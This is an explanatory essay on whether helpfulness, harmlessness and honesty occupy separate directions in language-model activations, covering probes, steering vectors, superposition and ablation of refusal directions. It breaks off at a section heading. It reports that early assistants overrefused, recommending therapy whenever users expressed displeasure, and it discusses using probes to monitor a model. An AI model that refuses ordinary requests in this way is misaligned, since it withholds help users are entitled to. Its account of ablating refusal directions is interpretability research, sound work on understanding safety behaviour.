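# Whether helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty occupy separate directions in a language model's activations

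## Helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty inside a language model

Helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty are three objectives that developers use to train and judge chat assistants. Each assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict text. The model converts each piece of text into a list of several thousand numbers, called an *activation*, and revises that list many times before it produces the next word. Some properties of a text or a reply, such as whether a statement is true, seem to correspond to *directions* in the space of these lists, so that the further an activation lies along a direction, the more of the property is present. If each objective has its own direction, an engineer might be able to adjust one without changing the other two. But adjusting one will change the others if the directions overlap or affect one another later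 in the computation.

### Three objectives and an early conflict

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed calling an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They chose these words partly because they are easy to remember. They describe a helpful assistant as one that attempts the task, asks for details it lacks, and suggests a better approach when the request is ill-informed. An honest assistant gives accurate information, describes its own abilities accurately, and expresses the right degree of confidence, so that when it claims to be 80% sure, it is right 80% of the time. A harmless assistant avoids insults and discrimination, declines to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences.

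Askell and colleagues did not claim that the three were independent. In an appendix they pointed out that helpfulness and harmlessness become a single criterion if harm is never in a person's interest and withholding a benefit always counts as harm. Honesty also follows from the other two, to the extent that people value it. They kept three headings because separate names make it easier to distinguish active harm from a withheld benefit, and because honesty seemed important enough to deserve separate attention. They also considered a fourth heading, "handleable", for an assistant that accepts correction. The list is a convenient way for people to divide up good behaviour, and a trained network need not divide its computation in the same way.

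Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted as soon as Anthropic trained for them. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) hired people to talk with a model that offered two replies at each turn. One group asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. Another group tried to provoke bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers trained preference models on these choices to score replies by how much people would like them, and used the scores as rewards in training the assistant.

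To measure the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, the researchers held the training set at about 42,000 comparisons and varied the share of each kind from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. A preference model trained on only one kind of data did significantly worse than chance on the other kind. Guessing would give about 50%, so a score below that means the model tends to put the two replies in the wrong order. This happens because a model that has learned only to reward compliance scores the more detailed robbery plan higher. Training on mixed data largely fixed this problem, and larger models were less sensitive to the mixture. When the researchers raised the weight on harmlessness tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

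Early versions of Bai and colleagues' assistants recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers thought this happened because flat refusals score very well on harmlessness and are easy to learn, while being useful takes a lot of skill. They partly fixed it by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They didn't collect a separate dataset for honesty but told workers that lying isn't helpful, so any honesty the assistants learned from this feedback was learned as part of helpfulness.

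This evidence concerns scores and replies, so it doesn't settle how a model represents the objectives internally. A model can represent two objectives separately even when they conflict over what to write. Bai and colleagues suggested that a preference model might first classify a request as reasonable or harmful, then score replies by a different standard in each case. If so, the conflict would arise in the final decision, and the information used to make it could still be represented separately. Anthropic's next method also handled the objectives in stages. *Constitutional AI* (2022) started with assistants trained only to be helpful, then trained them to be harmless.

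### How a transformer produces the next word

The models discussed here are transformer decoders, which first split their input into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and look up a vector for each. In *We Think, Therefore We Align LLMs to Helpful, Harmless and Honest*, Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2025) worked with several models of about 7 billion parameters, in which each token's vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through about 32 layers.

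A layer does not replace the vector. It computes something from it and adds the result:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + (\text{what layer } l \text{ computes from } x_l)$$

The running total $x_l$ is the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, and the stream does no processing itself. From here on, an activation is the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer.

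Each layer has two parts. The first consists of *attention heads*, 32 per layer in the 7-billion-parameter models above. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then adds information from their residual streams to the current token's stream in proportion to those weights. A word at the start of a question can therefore affect the vector at its end. The heads in a layer work in parallel, each in a small subspace (a set of directions and all their combinations), often with 64 or 128 dimensions, and their outputs are summed. The second part, a multilayer perceptron, applies a nonlinear function to each token's vector separately.

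After the last layer the model takes the final vector $h$ at the last token and compares it with a stored vector $u_y$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the comparisons into probabilities:

$$p(y) = \frac{\exp(h \cdot u_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(h \cdot u_{y'})}$$

The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A refusal therefore begins as a slightly higher probability for words like "I can't", and once those words are in the text, they affect everything after them.

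Even if two directions are at right angles at one layer, pushing the activation along one can change its position along the other at later layers. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, and what it adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Suppose the directions for harmlessness and honesty are at right angles at layer 10, and someone pushes the activation along the harmlessness direction. Its position along the honesty direction does not change at layer 10. But every later layer takes the altered activation as input and applies nonlinear functions to it, and one of those layers may add something along the honesty direction as a result.

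### Concepts as directions

The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction goes back to models that simply gave each word a vector. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding "woman" gave something close to "queen", as if a single step through the space meant a change of gender. The general claim is the *linear representation hypothesis*. In the form that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave it, an activation is a sum

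$$x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + x_3 W_3 + \dots$$

in which each $W_i$ is the direction of one feature and $x_i$ is the degree to which that feature is present.

They thought this likely because a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, which amounts to measuring how far the input lies along one direction. A later layer can therefore pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, added an argument from training. They built a simplified mathematical model in which binary concepts determine the next token. They proved that next-token prediction and gradient descent (the step-by-step procedure that adjusts parameters to reduce error) together push the differences for one concept to align, so that the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". The directions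 for concepts that vary independently end up nearly at right angles.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) give reasons for caution about extending this to something as diffuse as honesty. The strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent every feature as a direction, is false because some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that networks represent some features this way, is too loose for any single experiment to refute, and a result for one feature in one model does not transfer to another feature or model. The proofs of Jiang and colleagues also apply only to the last layer, whereas work on sentiment and toxicity has found steering most effective in the middle layers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which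 representations they count as the same.

In one of the survey's cases, Nanda and colleagues trained linear *probes*, simple classifiers that read a property off activations, on a small model of the board game Othello. Probes for black against white discs reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99%. The model represented the discs linearly, but by whose they were rather than by colour. "Harmlessness" might likewise fail to appear as one direction while some narrower property, such as "this request is dangerous", appears clearly.

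Lee and colleagues list truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with a user against the truth) among the features for which published studies report linear representations. Another survey, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), reports that Qian and colleagues probed a model at intermediate points in its initial training on plain text and found that concepts related to trustworthiness became linearly separable early. If so, training an assistant to be honest and harmless would start from distinctions already present in the model's activations.

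### More concepts than dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 directions that are all at right angles to one another. A model that handles ordinary language presumably needs far more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use *superposition*, which means they store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only almost at right angles. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

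Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to squeeze five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at a right angle, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, which gives a *cosine similarity* of about 0.31 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), so an active feature also registers at about 31% of its strength on each neighbour. This overlap is tolerable because the features rarely occur together and a nonlinear filter can remove some of it. The result holds for toy models, and they called it "very unclear" what to generalise from them to real networks.

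The number of dimensions that superposition requires depends on how many features are active at once. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved that if a layer holds $m$ features and at most $k$ are active at a time, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough for a linear probe to recover each feature, and not many fewer would work. The required number of dimensions therefore barely grows when the number of stored features doubles, but roughly quadruples when the number active together doubles. Most concepts in a language are rare, but an assistant's reply can easily call on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty all at once, so the rarity that lets features overlap with little interference in the toy models may not hold for these three.

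Garg and colleagues also distinguish the vector a model adds when a feature is present from the vector a probe uses to measure that feature. Either can be called the feature's "direction", but the two can differ. In their example, the vectors for "cat" and "happy" are not perpendicular, yet both features can be recovered perfectly because the probe for each is perpendicular to the vector for the other. Probes can therefore measure two objectives without interference even if the model's vectors for those objectives overlap.

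A small cosine similarity is weak evidence that a model has learned to separate two concepts, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64 (0.016) in magnitude. Lee and colleagues describe how this observation weakened earlier claims that models place unrelated concepts at right angles for a reason rather than by chance.

### One request, three objectives

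Kashyap and colleagues use medical guidance to show how the objectives work together, since the advice should be actionable, safe and correct. For example, a user might write that they have not slept for three nights and ask how many of their sleeping pills they can take at once. A model pushed toward helpfulness alone might reply with a number. One pushed toward harmlessness alone might decline and send the user to a doctor, since the user could be in danger; Anthropic's early assistants tended to respond this way. One pushed toward honesty alone might only explain that the limit depends on the drug, the strength and the person, none of which it has been told. A good reply would draw on all three objectives, probably by asking which drug it is, saying plainly that an overdose is dangerous, and explaining where to find the maximum dose.

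All three objectives depend on the model detecting early on that the message is about a drug, a dose and a possible overdose. If one layer represents this information and later layers use it both to determine whether to refuse and to select which facts to give, then the objectives share an input even where their directions are distinct.

Researchers usually test such directions by *steering*, which means finding a direction associated with some behaviour and adding a vector along it to the model's activations while the model runs, without changing any parameters. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used steering to make models more truthful. They looked for the attention heads whose outputs differed most clearly between true and false answers, and shifted those outputs toward the true side at every token. On TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions about which people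 often hold false beliefs, the share of truthful answers from a model called Alpaca rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. They also found a trade-off with helpfulness, and recommended tuning the strength of the shift to suit the user's needs. TruthfulQA scores answers for informativeness as well as truth, because a model that answers every question with "I have no comment" never says anything false.

Can one objective be read from a model's activations, or changed, without affecting the other two? The answer matters most obviously for steering. A vector that makes a medical assistant more truthful is of little use if it also makes the assistant evasive or more likely to recommend dangerous doses.

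Monitoring also depends on whether these directions are separate. Li and colleagues found that a probe on the activations of LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model, was 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's written answers, which suggests that a monitor could catch errors that are not apparent from the text. But if the honesty reading also changes whenever the subject is dangerous, the monitor will flag frank and accurate answers about overdoses.

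A developer whose assistant refuses too many medical questions but otherwise works wants to fix only that fault. Kashyap and colleagues warn that optimising for one objective can overwrite what a model has learned for the others. If that happens, a developer who makes the assistant refuse less also has to recheck whether it invents doses and whether it will explain how to poison someone.

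## What it means for two directions not to interfere

A researcher who calls two directions in a model "separate" could mean at least five things. For the harmlessness and honesty directions of a medical assistant, they are:

1. The directions are orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.
2. A push along the harmlessness direction leaves the honesty reading unchanged at the same layer. (A reading is the number a linear probe gives for an activation, which is the dot product of the activation with the probe's vector.)
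3. The two properties are statistically independent in the data, so the harmlessness reading gives no information about the honesty reading.
4. Ablating one direction, which means removing the activation's component along it, leaves the reading of the other unchanged in every later layer.
5. The behaviours change independently. An engineer can make the assistant refuse less often while its doses stay as accurate as before.

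Claims further down the list are harder to establish and more useful, but they do not strictly imply the ones above them. For example, behaviours could change independently even though the directions affect each other, provided that later layers cancel the effect. *Parasite Features* (2026) allows for this, since it says that two directions may influence each other while the model has mechanisms that offset the interaction in normal operation. Steering isn't normal operation, so an engineer can't count on those mechanisms to offset the interaction under strong steering.

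### Removing an overlap at one layer

Let $a$ be a unit vector for harmlessness and $b$ a unit vector for honesty, with a cosine similarity of 0.3. An engineer adds $5a$ to an activation $x$. The honesty reading becomes

$$b \cdot (x + 5a) = b \cdot x + 5 \times 0.3 = b \cdot x + 1.5$$

so a push of 5 along harmlessness has moved honesty by 1.5. To prevent this, the engineer can subtract from $a$ the part that lies along $b$, which gives $a' = a - 0.3b$. Now $b \cdot a' = 0.3 - 0.3 = 0$, and adding $5a'$ leaves the honesty reading where it was. The harmlessness reading moves by $5 \times (1 - 0.09) = 4.55$ instead of 5. Getting the full 5 takes a push of length 5.24, about 5% longer than before.

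The corrected push has to be longer when the two directions overlap more. At a cosine of 0.9 it has to be 2.3 times as long, and a model's output degenerates when the added vector is too large.

This correction stops a push on harmlessness from changing the honesty reading, but not the reverse. A push of 5 along $b$ still moves the harmlessness reading by 1.5, unless the engineer replaces $b$ with $b' = b - 0.3a$. With both corrections, a push along $a'$ or $b'$ changes only its own reading, even though the two vectors are not at right angles (their cosine similarity is −0.3).

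By that result, an engineer doesn't need orthogonal features if the vector used to change a feature can differ from the one used to measure it. This conflicts with a common view. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls two feature directions entangled if they are not orthogonal, and holds that the features can change independently only if they are. Its examples come from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "doctor" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "nurse", so a step meant to change gender also changes the profession. The paper's rule is correct when the same vector is used both to measure and to change a feature.

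### Reading vectors and pushing vectors

Garg and colleagues' distinction between the vector that measures a feature and the vector that adds it also matters for steering. A probe's vector $w$ and a steering vector $p$ are both lists of 4,096 numbers, and researchers often use one in place of the other. Yao, Li and Liu argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the two are different kinds of object because a change of coordinates affects them differently. If someone doubles the scale of the first coordinate, the first number in the steering vector doubles, but the first number in the probe's vector has to halve for the reading to stay the same. This changes the angle between the two vectors but not the product $w \cdot p$, which is the amount that adding $p$ changes the probe's reading.

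The two kinds of vector can also differ in what they do. *Parasite Features* describes a direction that changes whether the model writes a singular or a plural verb but does not distinguish singular from plural inputs, so a probe trained on inputs would miss it.

With separate vectors for reading and pushing, exact separation at one layer is always possible for three objectives. Take reading vectors $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and suppose only that they are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the other two. Stack them as the rows of a matrix $W$ and compute

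$$P = W^\top (W W^\top)^{-1}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad W P = I$$

The 3-by-3 matrix $WW^\top$ contains the dot products of the reading vectors, and it has an inverse because those vectors are linearly independent. Since $WP$ is the identity matrix, each column of $P$ is a push that raises one reading by 1 and leaves the other two unchanged. For example, if each pair of reading vectors has a cosine of 0.3, the push for helpfulness is roughly $1.16w_1 - 0.27w_2 - 0.27w_3$, with a length of 1.08. The engineer can add to it any vector perpendicular to all three reading vectors, and such vectors form a 4,093-dimensional space.

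The construction fails when there are too many concepts for the number of dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the smallest case, in which three independent concepts share a two-dimensional space. They can't all be orthogonal, and intervening on one affects the others. Three objectives in 4,096 dimensions are far below this limit, but all the concepts in a language probably exceed it. Once the reading vectors for the other concepts span the whole space, any push changes at least one of their readings. A push that leaves the harmlessness and honesty readings unchanged must then change some that nobody is measuring, perhaps for politeness or for the names of drugs.

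Later layers also compute with those other readings. Two changes to the activations can produce the same readings on the three probes at layer 10 and still lead to different replies, so separating the readings at one layer is easier than separating their effects on the reply.

### How much a small cosine proves

A cosine near 0 is weak evidence that a model keeps two concepts apart, because the cosines between random directions in 4,096 dimensions are also near 0, with a standard deviation of 1/64. The squares of a unit vector's 4,096 coordinates sum to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/64, and the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one behaves like a coordinate. About 95% of these cosines are within 0.031 of zero. A cosine of 0.02 between the honesty and harmlessness directions could therefore easily arise by chance, while 0.3 is 19 standard deviations from zero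 and needs an explanation.

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses random vectors as a control because, in a model with 2,048-dimensional activations, they are nearly orthogonal to the direction for the output language. If adding a random vector of the same length changed the language as often as adding the language direction did, the effect would not be specific to that direction.

The 1/64 figure gives every dimension equal weight, but in real activations a few dimensions carry most of the variation. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, studied 8,192-dimensional activations from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They put the effective dimensionality of their data at fewer than 100 in the main text and fewer than 200 in an appendix. The activations barely vary in the remaining thousands of dimensions, so a probe's coefficients there hardly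 affect its readings. Those coefficients are mostly noise, but they count in full towards the cosine.

Suppose, for example, that activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 0.01 along each of two others. Two probes with the vectors (0.1, 0.995, 0) and (0.1, 0, 0.995) have a cosine similarity of 0.01, which suggests that they measure unrelated things. But their readings have a correlation of 0.99, because almost all the variation in both comes from the first axis.

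Ying and colleagues correct for this with the *Mahalanobis cosine similarity*:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the vectors of two probes, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. This matrix shows how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' readings and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the expression is the correlation between the readings.

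They trained probes to separate true from false statements in several kinds of text, including definitions, empirical facts, fiction and sycophantic answers, and then tested each probe on the other kinds. They scored this transfer by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a false one (0.5 is guessing). A straight-line fit using the Mahalanobis cosine between two probes accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer between pairs ($R^2 = 0.98$), compared with 56% for the plain cosine. The plain cosine was near zero for most pairs, whether transfer was excellent (0.99 from definitions to empirical facts) or poor (0.60 from sycophancy to definitions).

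The gap was wider in simulations with known answers. Across five artificial data distributions, the Mahalanobis cosine had an $R^2$ between 0.957 and 0.999, compared with 0.012 to 0.553 for the plain cosine. Ying and colleagues have no theory that explains why the relationship is nearly linear. They also studied different kinds of truth, not truth and harmlessness, but the reason for distrusting the plain cosine applies to any two probes.

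The correction also changes the chance baseline. If activations varied equally along 100 dimensions and not at all along the rest, the correlation between two random probes' readings would have a standard deviation of about 0.1. A correlation of 0.15 between honesty and harmlessness readings could then plausibly arise by chance.

### Independence in the data

The Mahalanobis cosine is a correlation, so it depends as much on the chosen texts as on the model. Suppose the harmlessness and honesty vectors are exactly orthogonal, but the test set contains medical questions where the dangerous ones are also the ones the model gets wrong. The two readings will be correlated on that set, but they may not be on a set of easy safety questions.

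An image classifier first turns an image into a vector. Its score for "dog" and its reading for a concept like "stick" are both functions of that vector. Teneggi and Sulam (2024) prove in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* that, in three or more dimensions, the score can depend statistically on the concept even when the classifier is orthogonal to it. They therefore test for dependence directly instead of relying on the angle.

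Uncorrelated readings can also be dependent. If dangerous questions made a model's answers either unusually accurate or unusually inaccurate, in equal measure, the correlation between danger and accuracy would be zero. A monitor would still need to account for danger when estimating how far an answer's accuracy might be from the average.

A probe can pick up correlations between concepts in its training data. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the example of French text that is disproportionately about men. A probe trained on this text to recognise French could learn to use maleness as a clue. Its vector would then overlap with the direction for gender even if the model represented language and gender separately. Similarly, an honesty probe trained mostly on lies about dangerous subjects could learn to use danger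 as a clue to dishonesty.

### An inner product that fits the concepts

Park and colleagues also asked whether the ordinary angle between two directions is meaningful at a model's last layer. There the model's probabilities depend only on the dot products $h \cdot u_y$ of the final vector with the stored token vectors. Multiplying every $u_y$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and $h$ by the inverse transpose of $A$ leaves all the dot products unchanged. The altered model writes the same text, but the angles between its directions can change. Training depends only on the model's probabilities, so it does not favor one set of angles over another.

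They therefore measured angles with a *causal inner product*, a replacement for the dot product that gives 0 for every pair of *causally separable* concepts. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A switch from English to French and a switch from English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't become both French and Russian.

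Finding one directly would require the directions of thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues avoid this by assuming that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is independent of its value on a separable one. Learning that the word is French, for instance, shouldn't help anyone guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. From this they derive a family of inner products and use the simplest member:

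$$\langle a, b \rangle_C = a^\top \,\mathrm{Cov}(u)^{-1}\, b$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(u)$ is the covariance matrix of the stored token vectors. Ying and colleagues multiply by a covariance matrix and Park and colleagues by the inverse of one, because the first compare vectors that read activations and the second compare differences between the token vectors themselves. Both measures keep their value under a change of coordinates, whereas the plain cosine generally doesn't.

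Park and colleagues tested this idea on 27 concepts in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. They built each concept's direction from pairs of words that differ in that one respect. Under the causal inner product, most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, and most of the exceptions were pairs of related concepts, such as different verb forms or different pairs of languages. One concept, the relation between a thing and its part, did not seem to have a direction.

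They then multiplied the directions between words by $\mathrm{Cov}(u)^{-1}$ to get the directions in which to push $h$. When they pushed $h$ from male towards female, the odds of "queen" against "king" rose, while the odds of "King" against "king" stayed the same. After "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word. Here the vector used to read a concept differs from the vector used to change it, and using the right one for each purpose makes it possible to change one concept in the output without changing another.

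This result is hard to extend to harmlessness. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the method covers only two-valued concepts that a single token can switch, and no one-word swap turns a harmful reply into a harmless one. Park and colleagues also did not address the middle layers. Another problem is that the definition of separability requires every combination of values to exist. No reply to a request for bomb-making instructions is both fully helpful and harmless, so the two concepts may be separable for most requests but not for requests like this one, which matter most.

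The evidence from angles is weaker here too, because directions can be orthogonal by chance. The essay *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that such orthogonality occurs "practically everywhere". According to Yao, Li and Liu, Golechha and colleagues also object that whitening, the step of dividing out the covariance, can itself produce orthogonality. The pushes on "king" and "queen" are better evidence than the angles because they changed one concept's odds without changing another's.

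The plain angle is still meaningful to an engineer working with one particular model, because it describes that model. But anyone who wants to generalise from it should first show that the angle is stable across training runs, as Yao, Li and Liu recommend.

### What later layers do to orthogonal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested whether orthogonal directions interfere with each other as the computation proceeds. They used two directions that both influence refusal. The first, $v$, is a difference in means, the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. They found the second, $r$, by gradient descent, under the constraint that $r \cdot v = 0$.

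Ablating $v$ replaces each activation $x$ with $x - v(v \cdot x)$. Because $r$ and $v$ are orthogonal, this does not change $r \cdot x$ at that layer. Wollschläger and colleagues ablated $v$ throughout the model and measured, at each layer, the cosine between $r$ and the activation at the last token of 128 harmful requests. They compared the result with a normal run, then repeated the test by ablating $r$ and measuring the cosine with $v$. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, ablating either direction made the activations align less with the other in the later layers. Orthogonal directions also affected each other in tests with additional models and a larger set of requests. Wollschläger and colleagues plot the sizes of these effects as curves and give no summary number.

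They responded with a stricter definition. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are *representationally independent* over a set of layers if, at every layer $l$ in the set,

$$\cos(x^{(l)}, \lambda) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(\mu)}, \lambda) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(x^{(l)}, \mu) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(\lambda)}, \mu)$$

where $x^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(\mu)}$ is the activation at layer $l$ in a run that ablates $\mu$ at every layer. The definition covers both direct overlap and whatever the nonlinear parts of the network add along the way.

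Real directions can satisfy these equations only approximately, partly because ablation shortens the activation. A shorter activation with the same component along $r$ has a slightly larger cosine with $r$. For example, if the component along the ablated direction were a fifth of the activation's length, the cosine would rise by about 2% even if the two directions didn't interact. This effect can't explain the original result, in which the cosines fell.

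Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for a new direction while penalizing any change in these cosines. They applied the penalty to the first 90% of the layers, because extending it closer to the output constrained the model's replies too much. In Gemma 2 2B, the direction they found and $v$ barely affected each other. They later found several such directions, which bears on how many mechanisms produce refusal.

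So orthogonality at one layer did not guarantee independence in later layers, though a search that required independence could get close to it. The measurement covers only one token position and harmful requests, and it tests ablating the directions but not pushing activations along them. Both directions also relate to harmlessness, so a separate experiment would be needed to test whether a direction for honesty and one for harmlessness are independent. If such a pair passed only because a search selected it, the result would not show that the model itself keeps the two objectives separate.

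*Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in language models, uses a different test, which applies two interventions at layers 5 and 10 in one order and then the other, and measures how much the outcomes differ. If the directions shared mechanisms, the order should matter more. For the study's two directions, which it calls style and polarity, the mean difference was 0.719, against 0.915 for 100 random pairs. The study reports a p-value below 0.0001, but its own figures justify less confidence. The result lies at the 8th percentile of the random pairs, about 1.5 standard deviations below their mean, so roughly one random pair in twelve would show a difference at least as small.

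The order test can also miss interference. Adding $5a$ and then $5b$ at one layer gives the same activation as adding them in the opposite order, even when $a$ and $b$ overlap heavily. Order can matter only because of what the layers between the two interventions do, so a low score doesn't rule out the simple kind of interference, in which adding one vector changes both readings.

### From activations to behaviour

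*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tests independence by steering one concept at a time and using probes to measure the effect on all the others. The experiments used Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If the concepts were causally independent, steering one would barely change the probe readings for unrelated ones. Every autoencoder produced features that changed the intended concept, but steering them also significantly affected other concepts. The results were similar whether the concepts were weakly correlated in the training data or correlated as highly as 0.9, so removing a correlation from the data seems unlikely to be enough to remove the interference.

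Less overlap between features may still reduce interference, although even orthogonality doesn't guarantee that it disappears. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) describes a method for training a dictionary of almost orthogonal features so that interventions stay isolated. In a numerical example, lower overlap brought the model's output after an intervention closer to the output it should have produced.

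Probes can't show whether two directions interfere in the model's behaviour, because a changed reading may have no effect on the reply. A later layer might not use that direction, or might cancel the change. Two directions can also interfere in the reply without changing each other's readings. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, so anything that makes "I can't" more likely makes other replies less likely. If a push towards harmlessness leads the medical assistant to refuse the question about sleeping pills, the reply leaves out the maximum dose, even though the model may represent the correct figure as clearly as before.

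Whether two directions interfere can also depend on the strength of the push. Suppose that a model always picks its most likely token and that an accurate answer leads a refusal by 2 units of log-odds. A side effect of 1.5 in favour of refusing doesn't change the text. A push twice as strong, with a side effect of 3, turns the answer into a refusal. The behaviours would look independent in an experiment at the lower strength, but an engineer who doubled the push could not rely on that result.

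## How the directions are found, and how far they can be trusted

To test whether the honesty and harmlessness directions interfere, researchers first have to extract both from the model's activations. Most methods start from *contrast data*, two sets of texts that differ in the property of interest. For honesty, these could be pairs of replies to the same question about sleeping pills, one with the correct maximum dose and one with a false dose. The researcher runs the model on every text and records its activation at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over the reply. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), the methods differ mainly in how many texts they use, where they read the activations, and whether they transform the result further.

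### Three estimates from the same texts

The simplest estimate is the *difference in means*. If $h_i^+$ is the activation on the honest reply in pair $i$ and $h_i^-$ the activation on the dishonest one, then

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right)$$

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) used 50 pairs for each trait, and *Persona Non Grata* (2026) used 200. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* makes its pairs by adding two different answers to the same multiple-choice prompt. The calculation needs no training, but $v$ contains every average difference between the two sets, whether or not it relates to honesty.

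Another estimate is the *principal component of the paired differences*. Write $\delta_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-$ and find the unit vector $u$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (u \cdot \delta_i)^2$$

This is the direction along which the differences are largest overall. Since $u$ and $-u$ give the same sum, the researcher has to check afterwards which one points toward honesty. *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) also describes a variant that pairs activations at random, ignoring the labels, and takes the principal component of their differences. Both versions find whatever varies most, which may not be honesty.

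A *linear probe* learns to predict the label. The usual choice is logistic regression,

$$p(\text{honest} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(w \cdot h + b))}$$

where training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to fit the labels, and $w$ serves as the direction. To steer with it, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) scales $w$ so that its length equals the gap between the honest and dishonest averages along it. Li and colleagues used probes only to choose attention heads and then pushed along the difference in means. A probe gives little weight to properties that don't help it separate the two sets, but it will exploit any clue that does.

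The difference in means between honest and dishonest replies can reflect their length as well as their honesty. Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, the first for honesty and the second for reply length. In one pair, the honest reply is at (1, 3) and the dishonest one is at (−1, 2). In another, they are at (1, 6) and (−1, 1). The honest reply is longer in both pairs, so the paired differences are (2, 1) and (2, 5). Their average, which is the difference in means, is (2, 3), and it points more towards length than towards honesty. Moving an activation 5 units in that direction raises its honesty coordinate by 2.8 and its length coordinate by 4.2.

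Two more pairs, with the lengths swapped, add the differences (2, −1) and (2, −5). The table gives the cosine similarity of each estimate with the honesty axis before and after adding these pairs. The probe is a logistic regression trained to convergence with no weight penalty, so it finds the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups.

| Estimate | Honest replies longer | Lengths balanced |
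|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Principal component | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Logistic probe | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Balancing the lengths corrects the difference in means and the probe, but it makes the principal component useless. Length still varies more from pair to pair than honesty does, so the principal component now captures only length.

Researchers mostly choose an estimator by the results it gives. Ying and colleagues compared difference in means, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, which multiplies the difference in means by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. They chose logistic regression for its performance across different kinds of truth. *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI* (2026) uses the principal component because it made two style directions most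 distinguishable in a pilot model. Researchers testing whether honesty and harmlessness are separate couldn't choose an estimator by how distinguishable it makes the two directions, because that would favor finding them separate.

### Confounded contrast data

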